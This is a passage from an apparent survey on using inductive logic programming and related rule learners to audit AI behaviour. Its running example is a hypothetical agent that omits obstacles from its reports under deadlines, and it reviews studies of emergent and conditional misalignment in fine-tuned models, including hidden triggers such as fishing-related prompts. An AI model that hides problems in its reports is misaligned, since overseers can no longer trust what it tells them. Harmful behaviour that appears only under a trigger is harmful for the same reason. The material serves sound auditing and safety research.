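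She can narrow this down by comparing the new run with e3. If the new task was long, the two runs have identical descriptions and opposite outcomes. No set of rules in this vocabulary can fit both, so a second cause expressed in the same terms can't be the explanation. That leaves noise or a missing predicate, and repeating both tasks many times helps her tell which. If the agent sometimes mentions the obstacle and sometimes omits it on each task, its behaviour is partly random. If each task keeps producing its own result, the tasks differ in some way she hasn't written down.

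If the new task was short, a second cause is also possible. The rules "omits under a deadline" and "omits on short tasks" together fit all four runs. But allowing several rules makes it much harder to eliminate hypotheses. The vocabulary distinguishes eight kinds of task, and if a hypothesis may pick out any set of them, there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. The first three runs settle three kinds of task and leave 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses. For each of the five untested kinds, 16 of these predict an omission and 16 predict an honest report. Mitchell's chapter concludes more generally that a learner with no prior restriction on its hypotheses has no basis for classifying any case it hasn't seen. Any limit the auditor sets on the number or length of the rules is therefore an assumption about the agent.

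### How Popper uses the order to prune

Few modern ILP systems store boundaries. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced one that stores a growing list of prohibitions instead. They named it Popper, after Karl Popper, because it learns from refuted hypotheses. It repeats three steps:

1. Generate a hypothesis that no prohibition rules out, starting with the shortest.
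2. Test it against the examples.
3. If it fails, use θ-subsumption to prohibit every other hypothesis that must fail for the same reason.

If a hypothesis covers a counter-example, it is too general, so Popper discards it and all its generalisations. Popper also discards a hypothesis that misses a positive example, together with all its specialisations, because it is too specific. A hypothesis can fail in both ways, in which case Popper discards both its generalisations and its specialisations.

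Cropper and Morel illustrate this with a search for a rule that finds the last letter of a name. The positive examples are "a" for "laura" and "e" for "penelope", and the counter-examples are "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james". The first candidate tested, "take the first letter", covers neither positive example, so the search discards it and two narrower candidates. The next, "take the second letter", covers both positive examples but also gives "m" for "emma", so the search discards it and two broader candidates that contain it. These two tests remove six of the eight candidates, and the third test finds a correct rule, which reverses the name and takes the first letter.

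This pruning never discards a correct hypothesis, because a clause implies every clause it θ-subsumes. It can leave some wrong ones, because θ-subsumption misses some cases where one clause implies another. Short hypotheses tend to remove the most. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives this as part of the reason Popper searches in order of size. It adds that many small programs would also prune effectively, but Popper never generates them because they don't meet its definition of well-formed.

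Popper prunes further when a hypothesis covers no positive examples. Except in recursive programs, where one rule may depend on another, such a hypothesis contributes nothing to a larger one. Popper therefore discards every larger hypothesis that includes it or one of its specialisations, including some that fit the examples but carry a useless extra rule.

That is harmless when searching for the shortest solution, as Popper does, but an auditor wants every explanation that still fits. Given the first three runs, Popper would return the deadline explanation and stop. The auditor could change Popper to keep searching and collect every hypothesis that passes, but she would also have to turn off the pruning that can remove solutions other than the shortest.

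Such a list would also need its duplicates removed, because an auditor who counts the surviving explanations, or takes a vote among them, could otherwise count one explanation many times. In *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025) note that many rules in a search space differ only in the names of their variables. Detecting such duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, a problem with no known fast general method. They therefore use a faster check that removes many of the duplicates and always keeps at least one copy of each rule.

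### Rules that work only in combination

Requiring each rule to cover every positive example makes sense only if a single rule has to explain everything. In *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs*, Cropper and Hocquette instead had Popper learn small programs and then join them into a larger one. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026), Popper saves any non-recursive hypothesis that covers at least one positive example and no counter-examples. An optimiser then searches the saved hypotheses for the smallest combination that covers all the positive examples.

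The rule about short tasks therefore survives even though it misses e2, because it covers e1 and no honest report. "The agent omits obstacles on long tasks" covers the honest report in e3, so it is ruled out along with its generalisations, since any combination that includes one of them would also cover e3. But its specialisations have to stay. For example, "long tasks with a deadline" covers e2 but not e3, and combining it with the rule about short tasks fits all three runs.

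A hypothesis with recursive rules needs to be tested as a whole, as Popper does, because its rules together can cover cases that none of them covers alone. Suppose one rule is that the agent omits obstacles under a deadline, and another is that it omits them if it did so in the previous task. Together, the rules predict that it will omit obstacles in an unhurried task that follows a rushed one, which neither rule predicts alone.

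### When the agent behaves partly at random

All the methods so far rule out an explanation after one contrary run. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same task can produce an omission in one run and an honest report in the next. In his thesis *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, Wahlig (2021) notes that the original Popper system either overfits noisy data like this or returns nothing.

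Suppose the auditor runs the agent ten times on each of four kinds of task. The agent omits the obstacle in 9 of the 10 rushed runs where one person has both roles, 8 of the 10 rushed runs with two people, 1 of the 10 unhurried runs with one person, and none of the 10 unhurried runs with two people. The deadline clearly matters, but no explanation in her vocabulary fits every run.

| Explanation | Honest reports it covers | Omissions it misses | Literals | Total |
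|---|---|---|---|---|
| deadline | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| same person | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| both together | 1 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| either is enough | 12 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| never omits | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

#### Tolerating some errors

The simplest remedy is to allow each explanation a fixed number of errors. Progol, for example, has a setting for how many counter-examples a rule may cover, although Wahlig objects that this leaves much of the work of handling noise to the user. If the auditor allows four errors in 40 runs, only the deadline explanation passes. If she allows ten, the combined explanation passes too.

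The order still helps with pruning. Generalising a rule can never reduce the number of honest reports it covers, so if a rule exceeds the quota on those alone, all its generalisations can be discarded too. Likewise, if a rule misses too many omissions, so do all its specialisations, and they can be discarded with it.

The auditor can also change what counts as an example. She can repeat each task 20 times and record whether the agent omitted the obstacle in at least half of the runs. This removes most of the randomness, so the strict methods work again, but she misses behaviour that occurs in, say, one run out of ten.

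#### Trading errors against length

The *minimum description length* principle needs no quota. It favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest complete account of the data, counting both the hypothesis and its exceptions. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, apply it in a system called MaxSynth, which builds on Popper. The cost of a hypothesis is

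cost = number of literals + counter-examples covered + positive examples missed.

This is the last column of the table, and the deadline explanation wins easily.

MaxSynth has to prune more cautiously than Popper. The same-person explanation covers 10 honest reports, so all its generalisations cover at least those 10. The empty hypothesis, "never omits", scores 18, where lower is better. A generalisation with 8 or more literals therefore can't beat it, and MaxSynth discards it but keeps shorter ones. The same-person explanation also covers 10 omissions, so MaxSynth discards any specialisation with more than 10 literals, because it would have more literals than omissions it could account for. Even so, on one game-playing task with 10% noise, these rules cut the number of hypotheses tested from 21,025 to 136.

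Hocquette and colleagues tested MaxSynth by flipping the labels of some training examples. One task came from Zendo, a game in which players try to guess a hidden rule about structures made of coloured pieces. With 20% of the labels flipped, MaxSynth's rules classified all the new structures correctly, compared with 58% for Popper and 60% for Aleph. But on a game-playing task with no noise, Popper found the correct 11-literal program, while MaxSynth returned a 5-literal program with two exceptions that was 75% accurate on new cases.

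That second result should worry an auditor, since dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a secret trigger accounts for two omissions in a thousand runs, a rule with three literals adds more to the total that MaxSynth minimises than listing the two exceptions does, so MaxSynth would leave them unexplained. Hocquette and colleagues point out that one can easily weight the three parts of that total differently, so the auditor could make a missed omission count for ten.

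Very small samples cause the same problem. After the first three runs, "never omits" scores 2 because it misses two omissions, and the deadline explanation also scores 2 because it has two literals. MaxSynth starts from the empty hypothesis, which here is "never omits", and replaces it only with a hypothesis that has a lower score, so it would return "never omits".

Hocquette and Cropper compared seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. None was best everywhere. Minimising the number of errors gave 88% average accuracy, and minimising description length gave 83%. Minimising description length did badly with fewer than ten positive examples, as in the example above, but did best with more than a hundred. With fewer than a hundred, the most accurate approach was to minimise missed positives first, then the counter-examples covered. This produces rules that are too broad,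 which may suit an auditor who has seen few omissions and would rather investigate a false alarm than overlook a trigger.

The comparison also tested the common belief that shorter hypotheses predict better. Among hypotheses with equally few errors, choosing the shortest improved accuracy by 1% on Zendo and reduced it by 4% on a set of real drug-design tasks. Choosing the shortest helped mainly on artificial problems, whose designers often build in simple rules. An auditor has no guarantee that an AI model's behaviour follows a simple rule.

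#### Weighing the explanations instead of discarding them

If an agent omits obstacles in 85% of rushed tasks, counting the other 15% as errors in the rule misdescribes its behaviour. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) presents a method, related to description length, that learns rules with probabilities attached. The user can also specify in advance how much noise to expect, which an auditor could estimate by repeating a few tasks.

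One can also keep all the explanations and give each a weight. By Bayes' rule, an explanation's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gives to the latest observation. Suppose the three original explanations start with equal weights and each predicts the agent's behaviour correctly 90% of the time. The auditor then makes the fourth run, with a deadline and two people, and sees an omission.

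| Explanation | Before | After one omission | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadline | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| same person | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| both together | 33% | 9% | 1% |

Candidate elimination would have discarded the last two after one run. Here they could still recover if later runs supported them, but each run is less informative than it would be with a perfectly predictable agent. The expected gain from the fourth run is about 0.92 bits if the agent is perfectly predictable and 0.48 bits if it is 90% reliable. One bit is the gain from a test that is certain to halve a set of equally likely candidates.

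*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses weights in this way without a fixed vocabulary. Each hypothesis is an English sentence paired with a short Python program that makes it testable. Short sentences start with more weight. A language model proposes hypotheses and revises them as observations arrive, and the system keeps only a limited number at a time (70 in one of the paper's experiments). The language model also suggests several experiments, and the system picks the one with the largest expected information gain.

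They built the system as a model of human learning. On 250 puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, it matched people's average accuracy better with five proposals per example than an earlier system did with up to 500,000. In an online-shopping test, it chose more informative questions than a language model alone and was more likely to identify the product the customer wanted.

This method is useful for an audit because the language model can suggest conditions that nobody thought to put in the vocabulary, so the audit can still succeed if a predicate is missing. But a version space contains every consistent hypothesis in its language, while this method weighs only those that the language model happens to propose. It therefore gives no weight to a broad explanation that the language model never proposes, however well that explanation fits the evidence.

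The order of the evidence also affects the result, as it does for people. After seeing 30, 31 and 33, people tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that explanation even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three. Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider it a success that their system does the same. In an audit it would be a fault, because the favoured explanation could depend on which test was run first. Candidate elimination reaches the same version space in any order. An auditor using the weighted method could at least repeat the analysis several times with her runs shuffled and check whether the same explanations rank highest.

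## When does a narrow explanation hide a broader one?

An auditor can miss a broad explanation because nobody proposed it, but she can also miss one that was on her list from the start. After the first three runs of the office agent, the combined explanation and the deadline explanation both fit the results. Their predictions differ only for rushed tasks whose report goes to someone other than the assigner, which she has not tested. If she writes down the combined explanation and stops there, she misses the broader deadline explanation.

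A narrow explanation N hides a broader explanation B when:

1. both fit every test so far;
2. B covers every case that N covers, and some others;
3. no test has fallen among those others.

The gap between N and B is the set of cases that B covers and N does not. N predicts an honest report in the gap and B predicts an omission. If the agent behaves predictably, any test there would refute one of them, so the third condition follows from the first two. It no longer follows once the auditor tolerates some errors. A few tests may have fallen in the gap and contradicted N, and she may have put them down to chance, in which case her records already contain the evidence against N.

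### What 99% fidelity can conceal

Suppose the deadline explanation is true, and the company gives the agent 1,000 tasks. Of these, 100 have a deadline, and for 90 of those, the same person assigns the task and reads the report.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Omissions | Omissions the combined explanation predicts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deadline, one person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| deadline, two people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
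| no deadline | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which an explanation predicts the model's actual output. The combined explanation is right about 990 of the 1,000 tasks, so its fidelity is 99%. All ten errors are in the gap, where its fidelity is zero. Most of the score comes from the 900 unhurried tasks, which almost any explanation gets right, so even "the agent never omits obstacles" has a fidelity of 90%.

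The explanation's fidelity can also fall when someone acts on the explanation. If the company again has someone other than the assigner read every report, all 100 rushed tasks move into the gap and fidelity drops to 90%.

Testing at random is a slow way to find the gap. Only one task in 100 falls in it, so 100 random tasks have a 37% chance of missing it. The auditor would need 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the gap. If she knows where the gap is, she can set up a rushed task with two people and test it directly.

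### How many clean tests are enough?

One test in the gap settles the matter if the agent always omits the obstacle there. If it does so only sometimes, an honest report may be luck. Suppose it omits the obstacle in a share p of gap tasks. The chance that n independent tests all produce honest reports is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After n clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate in the gap is at most about 3/n. Sixty clean tests give a limit of 5%, and 300 give 1%. With very few tests, the approximation is slightly too high. For ten tests it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

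Only tests in the gap count towards n. Sixty tasks drawn at random from the company's workload would contain, on average, fewer than one such test. The tests must also resemble the gap tasks the agent will meet in use. Running one task sixty times puts a bound on the rate for that task but provides little evidence about the others.

Tests with no omissions rule out the claim that every deadline leads to one, but explanations broader than the narrow one may still fit the results. For example, the agent might omit obstacles in rushed tasks with two people only when the reader works for a client. If none of the sixty tests had such a reader, the auditor still can't rule out this explanation, though fewer cases remain untested.

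### Why testers stay out of the gap

People tend to choose tests that should succeed if their current explanation is right. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this in a 1960 experiment described in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, and would get one for every other triple that fits that guess. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule. For each triple that agreed with their current guess, they had proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 among the rest.

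Testing cases inside one's own hypothesis can sometimes show that it is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out Klayman and Ha's 1987 result on when it can. Only cases inside the hypothesis can refute it if it is broader than the true rule, and only cases outside can if it is narrower. If the two partly overlap, either kind can. So an auditor who holds the combined explanation and tests only rushed tasks with one person in both roles will never discover that the deadline alone is enough.

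Language models also tend to test cases that fit their own hypothesis, which matters if an auditor uses one to design her tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues had 12 models play 100 games in which the three examples came from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, and the rule was a broader one, such as animals. The more a model tested cases that fit its hypothesis, the less often it won (a correlation of −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, 75%, and only 27% of its tests fit its hypothesis. For the models that did not reason before answering, that share was between 66% and 82%, and none of them won more than 41% of their games.

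Models discover more rules when told to construct a triple opposite in some respect to the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. In a study by Jhaveri and colleagues, these prompts raised the average share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% among models that reason before answering. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in both studies, so the percentages are probably out of date.

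Ordering explanations from specific to general gives the auditor more precise guidance than "look for counterexamples". For each condition in her explanation, she can run a task that breaks that condition and keeps the others. For the combined explanation, these are the same two runs that distinguished the four candidates earlier. This method finds conditions that her explanation doesn't need, but it won't find a separate trigger that her explanation omits, such as a login failure.

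### Scores that reward the wrong scope

Researchers face the same problem when they describe in words what a single neuron responds to. The description "responds to pets" covers all inputs that contain pets, which may be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 measures for scoring such descriptions, most of them used in earlier studies.

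The first example uses an invented neuron and six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates for the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the right description.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Recall* is the share of activating pictures that the description covers. Pictures that leave the neuron inactive don't affect it, so widening "pet" to "animal" doesn't lower it. *Precision* is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. Activating pictures outside the description don't affect it, so narrowing "pet" to "dog" doesn't lower it. *Intersection over union* is the number of pictures that are both covered and activating, divided by the number that are covered, activating or both,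 so it falls when the description is too broad or too narrow.

A common way to check a description of a neuron is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. An auditor who reads only the runs in which the agent omitted an obstacle has the same problem, because "the agent always omits obstacles" fits every one of those runs.

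They then ran two tests on all 18 measures. Each test starts from a correct description, written as a list of the inputs that contain the concept.

- The *missing labels test* removes about half of the inputs from the list at random, which makes the description too narrow.
- The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the description too broad.

A sound measure should give a description a lower score when it is altered to be too broad or too narrow. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. This applied to both real neurons, from eight vision and language settings, and simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1 score (which combines precision and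 recall) and intersection over union. Recall never fell when the description became too broad. Precision fell for only 46% of the real neurons when the description became too narrow, and for none of the simulated ones.

Accuracy (another name for fidelity) failed both tests. Among the real neurons, it fell for 24% of the narrowed descriptions and 70% of the broadened ones. It misses the other changes because the neurons activate rarely. If a neuron activates for a share γ of inputs, removing half the labels from a perfect description lowers its accuracy by γ/2, and doubling the number of labels lowers it by γ. For a neuron that activates once in 10,000 inputs, both changes are too small to notice. The combined explanation of the office agent scores 99% for the same reason, since omissions in the gap are rare.

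Intersection over union gives a clearer warning. Over the 1,000 tasks, the combined explanation scores 90/100, or 0.9, and "never omits" scores 0. But if the auditor doesn't score the ten tasks in the gap, both the combined explanation and the deadline explanation get a perfect score on all five sound measures.

A sound measure can also fail because of how researchers choose the inputs. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but it failed the extra labels test when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, a common way to save money. They also warn that generating new test inputs from the description favours descriptions that are too narrow, a problem similar to that of the person who keeps trying triples like 8, 10, 12.

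In a second comparison, on neurons whose function was already known, correlation was best at scoring correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It got 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for accuracy and 0.67 for recall. Most of these neurons were in a network's final layer, so the metrics may rank differently on neurons in earlier layers. Passing the two tests is also only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

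### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*.

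A narrow explanation of the model's behaviour would be that it writes insecure code when someone asks for code. A broader one would be that it gives harmful responses on many subjects. All the training examples fit both explanations, and so would the results of any further coding tests. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the model about something other than code.

Betley's group also trained a model on the same code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code alone therefore could not explain the misbehaviour, and the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

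The measured rate of misbehaviour depended on which questions Betley's group asked. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Betley's group picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

#### Why training produced the broader behaviour

A follow-up by Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a generally misaligned model with one that misbehaves only on the trained task. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, report that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss (the error that training tries to reduce). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that it was more stable and had more influence on the kind of text the model first learned from. A general tendency to cause harm was apparently easier to learn than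 the same tendency restricted to one subject.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed while they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other training methods may still produce a narrower solution.

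The explanation that covers the fewest cases is not necessarily the easiest for a network to learn, so an auditor has less reason to expect a model trained on narrow data to misbehave only narrowly.

Training on a narrow task doesn't always produce broader misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. The models that did show it had learned, on average, 93% of the narrow task at the last saved checkpoint before the broader misbehaviour appeared. The narrow explanation can therefore be correct for one checkpoint and wrong for a later one from the same training run.

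#### Looking in more of the gap

The eight original questions became the standard test, but they can miss a lot. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the subject of its training data, so the remaining items tested only behaviour outside that subject.

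One study fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions and raised deception by 0.31. An auditor who relied on the standard questions would have kept the narrow explanation in both cases.

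Models differed widely, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may reflect a less capable model rather than a more harmful one. Domingues and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly.

#### One broad mechanism or several?

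If fine-tuning on several narrow datasets produces the same broad behaviour, one internal mechanism might explain every case. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, by how much they contributed to misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

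They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers reduced misaligned answers much less or not at all. This is good evidence of a shared component, although the final test used only nine prompts.

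Nadaf found a shared structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He told the model that the speaker was either reckless or careful, had it read identical responses in both cases, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. When he blocked this part of the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not isolate a mechanism for the broad behaviour alone.

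*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about explaining emergent misalignment by a single mechanism. Earlier work had found nearly the same "misalignment direction" in the activations of models trained on different harmful datasets, but all of those datasets consisted of advice. Li and colleagues added code datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

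The claim of a general direction was therefore broader than its tests supported. Haseeb and Tahir also found their shared heads using three sets of advice, so it is unknown whether those heads matter in a model trained on insecure code.

Li and colleagues also found that the misbehaviour weakens as prompts get further from the training data. They measured the distance of each of 822 prompts from the training data in the original model's activations, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly reports that misalignment appears more readily when training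 and test prompts share a functional structure.

An auditor who finds harmful answers on one subject far from coding has refuted the explanation that the model only writes insecure code, but she hasn't shown that it behaves harmfully on every subject. The best explanation may therefore lie between the two.

### When a broad explanation hides an exception

The same gap can mislead an auditor in the other direction. Suppose the agent omits obstacles only when there is a deadline and the same person is involved, but she reports that it does so under any deadline. Her explanation is again right on 99% of the 1,000 tasks, but in the other ten it now wrongly predicts that an honest report will omit obstacles.

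A mistaken broad claim is more dangerous when it is reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it did when they reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing. None of its answers to "I feel bored on a road trip" were misaligned, compared with 8.7% of its answers to "I feel bored on a fishing trip".

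The same pattern appeared when insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations made up the rest. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when an instruction told it to format its answers as Python code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour could also pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

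Running more of the standard tests would not have helped. A hundred clean answers to each of eight questions put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misalignment for those questions, but they don't bound the rate for prompts about fishing trips.

A claim that adds an exception to a model's good behaviour is also a broader explanation of its bad behaviour. "The model never misbehaves" is the most specific explanation of misbehaviour because it covers no cases. "The model misbehaves when the conversation turns to the sea" is more general, but tests that found no misbehaviour had hidden it. Whether a claim is broad or narrow depends on which behaviour it describes, so an auditor should state the behaviour before comparing two claims.

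### Which explanation should the auditor report?

There is good reason to assert only the narrow explanation until a test supports more. It doesn't cover untested cases, and a single test of a case that only the broader explanation covers can show that it needs widening. Research on emergent misalignment has several examples of conclusions that went too far. Besides the general direction, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes another, in which a few good examples first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. This quick cure was largely due to a difference in response length and disappeared when lengths were matched.

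When an auditor gives a narrow explanation of an agent's dishonesty, readers tend to assume that the agent is honest in the cases the explanation leaves out, even though nobody has tested those cases. Asserting the narrow explanation is therefore cautious only if the auditor also says what her tests didn't cover.

The researcher could report that the office agent omits obstacles in rushed tasks when the same person assigns the task and reads the report, and that she has not tested rushed tasks where one person assigns the task and another reads the report. The company can then check reports from the untested kind of task by hand until she has tested it. If she runs sixty such tasks and all the reports are honest, she can replace the warning with an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of dishonest reports.

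## What have relational learners explained about neural networks so far?

The office agent's auditor wrote her candidate explanations by hand. A relational learner can also generate candidates from a record of a network's decisions on many inputs. It uses the inputs as examples and the decisions as their labels, and the rules it learns serve as a readable substitute for the network, called a *surrogate model*. Ute Schmid's group at the University of Bamberg in Germany has done much of this work since 2018, mainly on image classifiers, which are far simpler than an agent that writes reports.

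### From highlighted patches to rules

People often explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, point out that highlighting can't show how those parts relate. Three windows may indicate a house if they are side by side and a tower if they are on top of each other, but the highlighted parts are three windows either way.

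LIME, a popular highlighting method, blanks out random patches of an image, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula that gives every patch a weight. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, combined LIME with the ILP system Aleph to get relational rules instead. They had to define the visual concepts in advance. The 2019 version, LIME-Aleph, extracts colours and positions automatically:

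1. LIME picks the few patches that matter most to the network's decision.
2. The program records the colour of each patch and its position relative to the others.
3. For each relation between two patches, the program swaps them and runs the network on the altered image.
4. If the network's confidence is still at least 80%, the altered image becomes a positive example. Otherwise it becomes a counter-example.

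Aleph then looks for rules that separate the two groups. It picks a positive example that no rule covers yet and builds the bottom clause for it. It then searches for a more general rule that uses only some of the bottom clause's conditions. It keeps the best rule it finds, removes the positive examples that the rule covers, and starts again with one of the remaining examples.

Rabold and colleagues say that Aleph searches from specific to general, while Zhang and colleagues list it among the systems that search from general to specific. Both are partly right, because Aleph builds the bottom clause from a single example but normally starts its search with short rules and adds conditions from that clause. It returns one set of rules and leaves out others that fit equally well.

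Rabold and colleagues tested LIME-Aleph on small pictures of coloured squares. They trained one network to recognise a green square to the left of a blue one. For one such picture, the swaps produced three positive examples and four counter-examples, and Aleph found the correct rule.

The second concept was a tower, which had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. For one tower, Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square stand directly on another square, and it classified 9 of the 11 examples correctly. When LIME selected one more patch, the rule became that a cyan square is above a blue one. Rabold and colleagues call these rules "too general". A stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top satisfies both rules but isn't a tower. The network classified 98.7% of its validation images correctly, so it would probably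 have rejected this stack, and testing it on that one picture would have shown that the rules were too general.

Ashwin Srinivasan, Lovekesh Vig and Michael Bain took a similar approach in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (2019). A deep relational machine is a neural network whose inputs are answers to yes/no questions about relations, such as whether a molecule contains two connected rings. These inputs are already logical statements, so the network is well suited to ILP. The researchers found rules that closely matched the network's predictions for cases similar to the one they were explaining. When several rules matched equally well, they used experts' views on which concepts were relevant to choose between them. The chosen rule should make more sense to a chemist, but the network may have relied on something a chemist would consider irrelevant.

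### The Picasso faces

LIME-Aleph explains one decision at a time, but Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, looked for rules that would explain all of a network's decisions. For their Picasso dataset, they made face collages with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their usual places or mixed up. They trained three standard convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, to tell the two kinds apart. Each network classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly.

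Aleph needs facts such as "this part is a nose", so the researchers trained detectors for eyes, mouths and noses. Each detector was a linear classifier that used the activations of one layer to mark where in the image the concept appeared. The detectors were imprecise, and some had an intersection over union of less than 0.25 with the correct areas, partly because later layers represent the image at low resolution. A program took the centre of each marked area as the part's position and worked out which parts were above or to the left of others.

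Aleph learned from 100 of the test images. For each class, these were the 50 images on which the network's confidence was closest to the boundary between the two classes. Here are the rules for two of the networks:

```
VGG16:
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth),
           top_of(A,B),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).

AlexNet:
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
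           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A),
           top_of(C,B), left_of(C,A).
```

Neither rule specifies what C is, but only an eye can fit the description. The researchers then compared each rule's predictions with the network's decisions on all 1,998 images.

| Network | What the rule requires | Fidelity | Images where rule and network disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
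| VGG16 | nose above mouth, an eye above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | an eye above and to the left of the nose, and above the mouth | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | same as VGG16 | 99.75% | 5 |

These scores include the 100 images that Aleph learned from, but this makes little difference. Even if the VGG16 rule was right about all 100, leaving them out would lower its fidelity only to 99.58%.

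### Which rule is more general?

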